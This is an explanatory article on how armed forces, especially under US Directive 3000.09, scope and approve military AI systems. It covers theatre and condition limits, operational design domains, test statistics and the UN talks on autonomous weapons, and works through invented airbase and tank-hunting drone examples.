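# Approving a military AI system for one theatre of operations: scope, guidance to commanders and operating assumptions

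## How armed forces approve an AI system for use

Armed forces restrict which weapons and software field commanders may use. Before a new system is used in operations, higher-level officials examine and approve it, often with limits. They may limit an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a named theatre of operations (the geographic area in which a commander conducts a particular military campaign), one task, one list of targets or one version of the software. The official or body that gives approval is the approving authority. The scope of approval is what that authority permits, including the places, times, conditions and human role.

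Treaties contain few of the rules and procedures for approving a military AI system. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) describes the procurement contracts, testing rules, doctrine and standard operating procedures that lie between international law and the battlefield. Much of this is not strictly law, and its quality varies from state to state. The United States publishes its main rules on autonomy in weapons, so outsiders can at least trace who decides what there.

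### From the ministry to the operator

At the top level, the defence ministry writes the policy. In the United States, this is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that assigns duties to each level. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The department's senior officials set testing standards and decide themselves whether certain autonomous weapons may be developed and later used.

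The armed service (the army, navy or air force) does most of the work. It designs or buys the system, tests it, arranges the legal review, trains the operators and certifies that training. It also has to monitor the system afterwards, in case a change in the design or the surroundings requires more tests.

A theatre commander, called a combatant commander in the United States, normally receives a system with its limits already set. The commander decides whether to include the system in the campaign plan and can request new capabilities through the chain of command. Under the directive, though, combatant commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. They may not decide on their own authority to use it in a way that needs senior approval.

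A unit or base commander, below the theatre commander, settles local matters such as where the equipment stands and what the crew does when an alarm sounds. These commanders can have wide discretion. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet* on defending American bases at home against drones describes a December 2025 policy that lets base commanders act beyond the fence line. The policy gave them 60 days to write procedures for their own installations, and the department deliberately kept the criteria for engaging a drone loose. The operator switches the system on, watches it and, where the design allows, stops it. Operators can decline to take a shot that the approval permits, but they cannot add targets to those it covers.

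The American approval chain is changing quickly, so an organisation chart of it may be out of date. In July, Scanlon reported a reorganisation by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that takes power away from the services (*Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, 2026). In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told approving authorities to treat delay in counter-drone requests as an operational risk (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). By November, he had issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, which sent finished legal reviews through a different lawyer and dropped a line about who would help coordinate a fielding review (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

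### Four permissions

People use the word "approval" for at least four different things.

One part of the approval process is the legal review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon or method of warfare can be used lawfully. Lawyers study the weapon and its intended use before any particular battle. US rules require them to check it against all applicable domestic and international law, above all the law of war. A weapon that passes can still be used unlawfully, as when a soldier commits a crime with a standard infantry rifle, and it may also be unreliable.

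The officials who approve a system for fielding must consider more than its legality. Fielding means making a system available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. For the autonomous weapons that need the most senior American approval, the directive lists seven things that officials must verify before fielding, one of which is that the legal review is complete. They also look at test results under realistic conditions, training, whether an operator can understand the controls, and arrangements for monitoring. A weapon that passes legal review can still be refused approval if, for example, its crews have not been properly trained.

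Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority, issued for a particular operation, that govern when, where and against whom force may be used. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as a mixture of military and political requirements within legal limits, and suggests that they could confine an AI system to a zone, a list of tasks or a period of time. The same weapon can therefore operate under loose rules in one campaign and very strict ones in the next. American officials who approve fielding consider the rules of engagement that apply or that they can reasonably expect to apply. They are therefore partly guessing, and the actual rules may arrive later and be stricter.

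The order for a single mission comes last, and is an instruction from a superior to a subordinate. For AI systems, Vestner expects settings to serve much of the order's purpose, with staff entering the objectives and constraints and operators adding input as events unfold. At a base with automated defences, the order might be "automatic mode, eastern sector, until 06:00".

Having one of these permissions does not grant another. Rules of engagement that allow troops to shoot down drones do not make an untested interceptor fit for service, and the rules for an operation may forbid the use of an interceptor that is already fully fielded. The September 2026 memo, for example, told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and it cut repeat safety reviews (*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace*,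 2026). It did not change the rules on operational use, so a base could get its equipment approved much faster without gaining any more authority to fire.

These four approvals are the minimum. The same memo also covers permission to connect a system to military networks and to use radio frequencies, and a system that lacks either one may be useless even if the lawyers and generals have approved it.

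### Four kinds of system

The route to approval depends partly on the kind of system, but Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The American definitions at least have a clear principle. They classify systems mainly by what the human operator does and much less by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

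An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One example is a ship's defensive gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself after a sailor puts it in automatic mode. If the sailor can stop it, the gun is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous because it needs no further input to fire.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target the pilot has picked. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A drone that circles over a valley looking for any tank of a given model is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person launched it and chose what it would look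 for.

Decision-support systems inform or recommend a military decision without carrying it out. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources, including social media. It detects and tracks objects and can alert staff when a condition they have set is met, such as vehicles gathering at a certain bridge. People then decide what to do about the vehicles. Since such software is not itself a weapon system, the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it.

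General-purpose models can do many tasks that nobody specified in advance. A headquarters might use a large language model, the most familiar kind, to turn a night's reports into a one-page briefing. The same model could also draft a supply request or rank a list of targets by priority. This makes it hard to say exactly what an authority has approved when it approves "the model". The categories also overlap within single products. MetaConstellation, for example, lets users ask questions in plain English.

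Wood and colleagues observe that a system's characteristics alone rarely determine whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more. Their point is mainly ethical and legal, but context also matters for a technical reason when the system is a trained model.

### Why a trained model depends on where it is used

An artillery shell's flight depends on its weight, its charge, the wind and the density of the air. Engineers understand these influences well enough to write tables for them, so a gun crew that moves from a cold plain to a hot desert can correct its aim. Conventional munitions, especially those with sensors, also fail in unfamiliar conditions, so AI differs from them only in degree, but the difference is large.

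Developers build a drone detector by collecting radar tracks and camera images, labelling each one "drone", "bird" and so on, and letting an algorithm adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developers do not write the resulting rule themselves, and it may depend on any feature that happened to separate drones from birds in those examples. That feature may exist only where the team collected the data, such as a pale, empty sky behind every drone, and the detector may be less accurate where it is absent. This kind of difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift.

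Performance can change a great deal even if the model is no worse at recognising any particular thing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a detector mistakes 1 bird in 1,000 for a drone. It also mistakes 1 distant light aircraft in 20, because the training data contained few aircraft. Its false-alarm rate among harmless objects is then

false-alarm rate = (share of birds × 0.001) + (share of aircraft × 0.05)

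At a site where 99% of the harmless objects are birds and 1% are aircraft, the system would raise about 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 harmless objects. Where half are birds and half are aircraft, the same software would raise about 25.5 per 1,000, seventeen times as many. The second figure may be too low, because it assumes that the error rates for birds and for aircraft are the same at both sites. New backgrounds, weather and species of bird can raise those rates, and tests at the first site cannot show by how much.

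An enemy can also cause the shift on purpose. The US directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the possible causes of failure. For weapons that go through the most senior review, it also requires a process for monitoring changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and how the weapons are used.

Developers state an operational design domain, the conditions they designed and tested a system to work in. An approval rests on operating assumptions, which are statements about the environment, enemy, system or operators that must be true for the test evidence to apply. One example is "Aircraft are rare here." If that turns out to be false, engineers may be able to retrain the model on local data, but this creates a new software version that the old tests do not automatically cover.

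### An invented example: two airbases

Imagine a system that protects an airbase from small drones. Everything in this list is invented.

- Radar and cameras watch the sky, and a trained model classifies what they detect. When it classifies something as a small drone, the system launches an interceptor that rams it.
- One operator supervises. The system needs no further input to engage, but the operator can call off an interception before impact.
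- Engineers tested it at a remote desert airbase with few birds, almost no civilian aircraft and no houses nearby.
- The approving authority, a headquarters above both base commanders, has permitted its use at that base only, against small drones only, with the software version that the engineers tested.
- A second commander wants the same system, with the same software, at a base beside a busy civilian airport.
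- Nobody has tested it at the second base.

In American terms, this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such weapons can skip the most senior review and go through ordinary approval if they defend bases against sudden or massed attacks and engage only objects, not people.

The airport involves people outside the armed forces. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, abruptly announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, then lifted it within hours. Sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) blamed a dispute inside the government over a counter-drone laser from a nearby Army base. The Department of Homeland Security had used the laser days earlier to shoot down an object, which one source said was a balloon. Unnamed officials cited by the German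 broadcaster DW said that the Army had gone ahead without FAA approval, before a meeting planned for 20 February. The administration said instead that drones belonging to Mexican cartels had crossed the border. AI may not have played any part in shooting down the object, but a dispute of this kind is far less likely over an empty desert.

Several departments have since signed an agreement on counter-drone systems but have not published its text. Under the agreement, the FAA assesses the safety risks of proposed systems in the United States and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

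If the two bases were American, the second commander would still have a fairly strong case. Under the September memo, approving authorities must draw on earlier approvals and test data when they decide comparable cases, and give interim or conditional approvals where testing supports a low or manageable risk. They must give written reasons for any refusal. Where the system, its configuration and the use case all match those in an earlier weapons safety review, the services may not carry out another one unless a material change has introduced a new risk. Here the system and configuration are the same, and the commander would argue that the use case is too, since both bases need protection from small drones. An engineer who had worked through the false-alarm figures would probably call heavy airliner traffic a material change. That leaves open which parts of the first approval still hold at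 the second base.

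## What a limited approval specifies

The headquarters has to compare each line of the first airbase's approval with conditions at the second, beside the airport, to decide which parts still hold there. This comparison works only if the lines are specific. An approval "for base defence in the southern theatre" would be almost useless here, since it might cover both bases.

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government set up, proposes legal, ethical, operational, spatial and temporal parameters for military AI. An approval for one system must be more detailed. The table below splits its scope into eleven dimensions, using the example of the previous section's drone, which circles over a valley looking for tanks of one model. The figures are invented.

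| Dimension | Vague limit | Limit that people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The northern valley | Inside a boundary with listed coordinates, at least 3 km from the two villages on the map |
| Duration | For the length of the offensive | 40 minutes per flight; no launches after 30 June |
| Task | Support for ground forces | Attack tanks on the valley road; no scouting for artillery |
| Target type | Enemy armour | Tanks of one named model; no other vehicles and no people |
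| Number of engagements | As many as necessary | One attack per drone, six drones a day |
| Physical environment | Good weather | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, no snow on the ground |
| Civilian presence | Few civilians | No civilian vehicle on the road during two hours of continuous surveillance before launch |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | Moderate jamming | Satellite navigation works at launch; launches stop if troops find a kind of decoy that the testers did not use |
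| Human role | Appropriate oversight | One certified operator for every two drones, with live video and an abort control that works until five seconds before impact |
| Software version | The current release | Version 4.2, with a matching digital fingerprint; no learning during use |
| Input data | All available sources | The drone's own camera and the map issue of 1 March |

A limit is checkable if two people with the same facts would agree on whether it is met, and if they can get those facts before the system acts. "Good weather" fails because officers will disagree about what it means. "No civilians within 2 km" is clear enough, but useless if nobody is watching the area.

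A limit can pass both tests and still restrict the wrong condition. Visibility is easy to measure, but if the drone's software misidentifies vehicles because of the long shadows at dawn, the crew can follow the 5 km rule every morning and still hit the wrong vehicle.

### Where the dimensions get difficult

The task is hard to define for agentic AI, software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may reassign units. It could move a maintenance unit between support areas or, an hour before the main attack, take away the unit screening it. "Reassigning units" covers both, and a tester who treats them as the same may test only the harmless one. A better limit would list the units that the system may not move without a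 commander's signature, and the hours before an operation when it may not move any.

A version number has a similar weakness if the system keeps a memory. In another of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. The relieving officer cannot tell which parts of the picture the system observed and which it inferred. The system's behaviour has changed since the tests, but its version number has not, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again. An approval for such a system should also cover what it may remember and when the crew must clear its memory. These limits make the system less useful to the officers, because the memory is a large part of why they wanted it.

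Input data can also change without notice. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, discusses networks in which one sensor finds a possible target, another component confirms it and a third attacks it. The components may swap roles depending on the circumstances. A base that connects its neighbour's radar has therefore changed the system, even if the software stays the same, and an approval that names only the interceptor would not account for the change.

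The human role attracts the most political argument. According to the peace organisation WILPF, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" at UN talks in March 2026. An approving authority can mostly avoid that dispute by specifying how many operators there must be, what they must be able to see and how many seconds they have to stop an attack. These requirements are easier to agree on than the principle of human control, and an inspector can check them.

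### Theatre as a limit

Limiting an approval to one theatre is attractive because everyone knows where the theatre ends and which commander is responsible for it. The system's performance depends on light, weather, clutter, civilians and the enemy, which often vary with place. The theatre is therefore a proxy for these conditions, and how good a proxy it is depends on the case.

A change of season can raise the false alarm rate even when the theatre, the base and the software stay the same. Suppose the engineers tested the desert airbase's system in early summer, and thousands of migrating cranes pass over in October. If the software mistakes 1 crane in 50 for a drone, cranes now make up 30% of the harmless objects in the sky, and the error rates for everything else are those from the earlier example, false alarms rise from about 1.5 to about 7 per 1,000 harmless objects.

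A limit by theatre can also wrongly exclude places similar to those where the system is approved. Another desert base 3,000 km away, in a different theatre, might have the same sparse birdlife, closed airspace and kinds of hostile drone. The limit forbids using the system there, although most of the test evidence probably carries over. The base goes without a working defence until someone approves the system again, and people can die because of that delay too.

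The front line can also move within the approved theatre. Suppose a headquarters uses a decision-support system that marks likely enemy vehicles in drone video, and its developers tested it over open farmland. Within a week the front moves 15 km, into the outskirts of a city. The video now shows buses, delivery vans, rubble and vehicles half hidden under roofs, and many of the people in it are residents. The headquarters is still using the system inside the theatre, so it has not broken the limit. A tighter boundary that excluded the city would have helped only if the approving authority had guessed which way the front would move.

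Limits by place still have practical advantages. A duty officer can apply one without having to judge anything. Pilots, allied units and civil air traffic controllers can all read the same line on a map, and engineers can often build it into the software. I think most test engineers would say the best argument is that a system that works at a site has coped with everything there, including things nobody thought to write down, such as the local dust or reflections from a particular hangar roof. Moving the system to a "similar" site removes that protection without anyone noticing.

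Limits by condition are closer to the causes of failure than limits by theatre. If a detector works poorly in snow, a limit on snow suspends its use in any theatre when snow falls and restores it after the thaw. But a list of conditions includes only those somebody thought of, and someone has to keep measuring them. Often this is the unit that wants to use the system, and a battalion trying to take a town may not judge impartially whether the town has "few civilians" in it.

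The two kinds of limit, place and conditions, work better together. The crew may use the system only inside the approved area and while all the conditions hold, and must stop if any condition fails. A commander outside the area still has no permission when all the conditions hold there, but does have good grounds for a quick application. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a compendium of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons in air, land and naval warfare, each with legal questions. Drafters could test a proposed scope by asking two officers to apply it to a few of these scenarios and seeing where their answers differ.

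### Operational design domains, on roads and in war

Automated driving has the best-developed way of limiting a system by condition, called the operational design domain. The term is usually defined as in SAE International's engineering standard J3016, where geography is one example of a condition, along with weather, time of day and features of the road or traffic. A robotaxi company might declare a domain that covers a mapped part of one city, includes only roads up to 70 km/h and excludes snow.

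The scope of approval should fit inside the domain the engineers designed the system for. It will often be much smaller, because an authority can have legal or political reasons to forbid a use that would work well.

Developers cannot test a car on every road in every kind of traffic, so they declare a domain, list what the car must be able to do in it, build scenarios from that list and report how much of the domain their tests have sampled. Richard and colleagues suggest doing the same for agentic AI in command and control, the work of directing military forces. Their "bounded mission envelope" confines trust in the system to one role, such as advising or planning, in a stated context. It also gives testers something to measure their coverage against, since they cannot list everything such a system might do. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude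 that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think narrower claims are achievable if testing methods mature.

They also raise the obvious objection that war is harder to specify than driving. A driving domain is fairly easy to state in advance, because weather, classes of road and speeds are known quantities, but an enemy changes the conditions to exploit a system's weaknesses. An opponent who learns that a detector misses drones flying low along a dry riverbed will send them along the riverbed. Robotaxis have also faced deliberate interference (in 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets), but not a sustained effort by an army.

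A declared domain still has value despite this objection, but it has to include the enemy, and that part will probably go out of date first. The approval can list the countermeasures that testers used and tell crews to stop when they meet a new one. That helps against a strange decoy in a field, but not against a trick that no one notices, such as a coating that makes a drone look slightly more like a bird to the radar. Richard and colleagues suggest that future work could generate adversarial test scenarios automatically from a declared envelope, which might find some of these tricks before the enemy does.

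### How much testing supports a limit

Suppose the desert team carries out 300 test runs. In each run, one harmless object, usually a bird, crosses the sky while the system is in automatic mode with the interceptors disconnected. A launch decision counts as a failure, and the system makes none.

This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

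(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. The team would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a bound of 0.1%. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions that the team sampled. If 12 of the 300 runs involved a civilian aircraft and all 12 were clean, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 22% for aircraft alone. There were no runs in October conditions, when cranes are present, so there is no bound for that month. Engineers can argue that cranes are similar enough to the birds they tested, and they may be right, but the approval then rests mainly on that argument rather than on the 300 runs.

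Whether the runs are independent matters just as much. If the team made its 300 runs over 30 days, ten a day, and runs on the same day tend to succeed or fail together because of the light, the effective number could be nearer 30. The bound would then be about 10%. According to Richard and colleagues, this problem is worse in agentic systems because an early variation carries through all the later steps, and dependent errors make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

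This arithmetic explains much of the appeal of a narrow scope. An authority that wanted separate evidence at the 1% level for day and night in each of four seasons would need eight sets of 300 runs, or 2,400. Approving only summer days takes 300. A tight limit may therefore reflect the test budget more than any known danger outside it. A commander who asks for a wider limit is in effect asking for a larger test budget.

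A limited approval can restrict both how long the system stays in automatic mode and how many launches it makes. If the true failure rate were 1% per harmless object, the chance of at least one wrong launch would be about 10% after ten such objects and 63% after a hundred. A shorter period in automatic mode lowers that chance by exposing the system to fewer objects. A cap on launches requires somebody to check what is happening before mistakes accumulate.

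### What the ICRC and the UN talks propose

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has recommended limits of this kind since 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, and it suggests using them only where no civilians are present.

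Governments discuss the subject in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December, goes further and would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, for instance by learning during use.

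The draft ties these limits to a legal rule that prohibits the use of such a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. On that reading, a limit on area or time is one way a commander keeps the effects within the law.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore the rule that autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC thinks this restriction is essential, but it was missing from a new draft by July 2026. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. A list of tanks should stay valid for as long as an approval lasts, but a list that includes buses carrying soldiers could be wrong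 within the hour.

The ICRC's rule suits the tank-hunting drone but fits the airbase less well. The same small quadcopter can carry a grenade or a civilian's camera, and the system cannot tell from the drone's shape which it is carrying. A list of targets therefore cannot protect civilian drones near the airbase, so they have to be protected by closing the airspace.

The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the chair describes one of the measures on human control as essentially the 2023 language, clarified to make it operational. The chair also considered terms like "substantially" too ambiguous and preferred "material". That word may not be much clearer to an engineer who has to decide whether a software patch is a material change.

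The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with resulting loss of life, without intervention by the operator. It is debatable whether this covers an interceptor that only rams uncrewed drones. Türkiye said for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that it reads the references to human judgement and control as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as an incomplete record of progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states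 that supported using the group's work for negotiations.

On 21 November 2026 a UN arms review conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. It gave experts two years to draft a text but left open whether the text will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Most states favoured a binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), while the United States and Russia were among those reluctant. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to those two countries' opposition. The general law of armed conflict still applies, but the November decision does not oblige any approving authority to set a perimeter or a maximum number of engagements.

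These talks concern weapons, so they leave out most decision-support software. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, does include it. States that endorse the declaration agree, without any legal obligation, that their military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that they should test it within those uses. The declaration sets no limits on area or duration, but approving a general-purpose model for "staff work" still seems unlikely to satisfy it.

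### A sample approval for the desert airbase

Here is how a one-page approval for the first airbase might look. It is invented, like the base.

- Permission: The regional air headquarters permits the commander of the desert airbase to use the counter-drone system in automatic mode within the limits below. Manual mode, in which the system launches only on the operator's command, has a separate approval.
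- Area: Interceptors may fly within 4 km of the control tower and below 600 m. This approval covers no other base.
- Duration: 1 August to 30 September, which is before the crane migration. Automatic mode may run for up to four hours at a time.
- Task: Stop small drones from reaching the base. The crew may not use the cameras to watch people or vehicles outside the fence.
- Targets: Objects that the software classifies as one of the five drone types in the test report. Friendly drones stay on the ground while automatic mode is on.
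- Engagements: Six launches in any 24 hours. After a launch at anything other than a drone, automatic mode stays off until headquarters agrees to restore it.
- Physical environment: Daylight, visibility above 5 km, wind below 12 m/s and no dust-storm warning.
- Civilian presence: Air traffic control has confirmed within the past hour that the airspace is closed to civilian aircraft. A patrol has confirmed that day that nobody is camping or herding animals under the interceptors' flight area.
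- Enemy countermeasures: The tests included radio jamming and balloon decoys. They did not include lasers aimed at the cameras or more than four drones at once. If either occurs, the crew switches to manual mode.
- Human role: One certified operator watches the system and has no other duty. The abort control must work until three seconds before impact, and the crew tests it at the start of each watch.
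- Software: Version 2.3. The crew checks its digital fingerprint at the start of each watch and installs no updates.
- Input data: The base's own radar and its two cameras.
- Evidence: 300 independent daytime runs with harmless objects in early summer, with no decision to launch. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% for that mixture of objects. For civilian aircraft alone (12 runs) it is about 22%.
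- If any limit fails: Switch to manual mode, record the time and tell headquarters within the hour.

The second commander can reuse much of this page unchanged. The task, the software version and the operator's duties do not depend on the airport, and the list of drone types needs to change only if the enemy there flies different ones. Headquarters could redraw the area on a map in an afternoon.

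The request is hard to reconcile with the line on civilian presence. A busy airport cannot close its airspace for four hours in the middle of the day, and 12 runs with aircraft are far too few to support using automatic mode among airliners. The commander might offer to use the system only at night, when the airport is shut, but all the test runs took place in daylight. Until someone pays for night tests, or for a few hundred runs with real air traffic and the interceptors disconnected, headquarters has evidence for manual mode at most. Manual mode has a separate approval, and headquarters would still need to check whether the evidence behind it holds beside an airport.

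## The US rules on who approves autonomous weapons

If both airbases were American, the second commander's request would probably not need a decision from the most senior officials in Washington. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires three top officials to approve some autonomous weapons. The rest go through the ordinary approval process, as an interceptor that protects a base from drones normally would. If a unit took the same interceptor to the front to hunt drones over enemy territory, the three officials would have to approve it.

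The rules below come from the January 2023 version of the directive, parts of which may be out of date. The department issued it to replace the first version, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Searches in early December 2026 found no published update, but the department may have issued one without releasing it.

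### Which weapons need senior review

In a senior review, top defence officials decide whether the armed forces may develop an autonomous weapon and, later, whether they may field it. The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as "fire and forget" missiles.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
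- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by engaging only materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

Any other autonomous weapon needs senior review. Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the armed forces intend to use it, so the same interceptor can be exempt in one role but not in another. Exempt weapons still go through tests, legal review and the ordinary approval process. Officials must also record why the exemption applies, once before development and again before fielding.

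The directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. A scouting drone that navigates on its own needs no approval under these rules as long as it is unarmed, however sophisticated its software.

### Who signs, and what they check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, must approve a weapon both before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports these officials and can advise an armed service on whether a weapon needs the review.

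The development review can come fairly late, when engineers may already have built a good deal. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any operational use, however the department acquired the weapon, so a service can't avoid the fielding review by calling the weapon a prototype.

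The officials must verify seven things at each stage. This table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Demonstrations have shown this with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
| Time and area | The weapon completes an engagement within the time and area its users intend, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate check |
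| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, and so is monitoring |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
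| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The check on time and area applies to a single engagement. For example, a drone that has searched for 40 minutes without finding a tank should end its search or request instructions, and should not drift into the next valley. The check does not restrict the theatre in which a commander may launch the drone.

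The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements (the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target) to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It also specifies that this does not mean making a weapon as safe as possible by never firing it. If the desert airbase's system had needed senior review, the three officials could have accepted its 1% upper bound or demanded 0.1%, and either decision would have complied with the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

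### When a weapon outgrows its approval

A weapon that has passed senior review must pass both stages again if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operational environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Smaller changes do not require another review.

The drone that hunts one model of tank needs senior review because it does not defend a base or a vehicle. Suppose the three officials approved it for open farmland, against that tank model and against an enemy known to use inflatable decoys. Under this scope clause, a version that also attacks supply trucks would almost certainly need another review, because it has a new set of targets. A software patch that corrects the clock probably wouldn't. Retraining the model on 10,000 new images is harder to judge,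 because the structure of the software stays the same but the drone may classify some vehicles differently.

The directive gives no test for "substantially". The other half of the clause depends on whether a change falls outside the earlier approval, so it helps only if that approval was specific. If officials approved "land warfare in all climates", even a move from farmland to a city might not need a new review. If they listed the terrain, the season and the decoys, smaller changes would fall outside the approval.

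The clause is harder to apply when the weapon itself has not changed, because it refers to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons. A commander who moves an unmodified drone from farmland to a city could argue that it is the same weapon and needs no new review. Others could argue that the directive must treat a new intended use as a modification, because it lists environments and enemy countermeasures, which are not features of the weapon. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but the wording does not settle the question.

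### What combatant commanders owe

Paragraph 2.12 of the directive closes much of this gap. It requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in keeping with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. The duty applies whether or not anyone has modified the weapon. If the engineers tested the drone only over farmland, a commander who sends it into a city risks breaching paragraph 2.12 even if the scope clause does not apply.

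The paragraph also requires commanders to ensure that nobody employs or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific senior approval. Because the rule covers employment as well as modification, using an unchanged weapon in a new way is enough to trigger it if that use falls outside the exemptions.

The words "consistent with" still leave room for judgement. Testing can never reproduce every condition of a campaign, and a rule against any untested condition would prevent every weapon from being used. The directive does not specify how closely the conditions of use must match those tested, or who decides when a commander and a test engineer disagree. A commander who wants certainty has to ask before using the weapon. Formal requests for new capabilities go through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

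The directive limits approvals by operating conditions rather than by named theatre. Each approval covers a weapon and its intended uses, and "operational environments" may mean terrain, weather, the density of civilians or all of them. A weapon approved for deserts could therefore go to a desert in another theatre without a new senior review, while the same approval might not cover a city inside the original theatre.

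The terms of an approval can still come close to limiting it to one theatre. Expected countermeasures depend on the enemy, which often differs between campaigns. Before fielding, the officials also take into account rules of engagement, which are specific to an operation. The directive does not stop the officials from naming a theatre in the approval, and paragraph 2.12 would then oblige every combatant commander to respect that limit. If no theatre were named, a commander elsewhere with similar terrain and a similar enemy would have a fair case for using the weapon.

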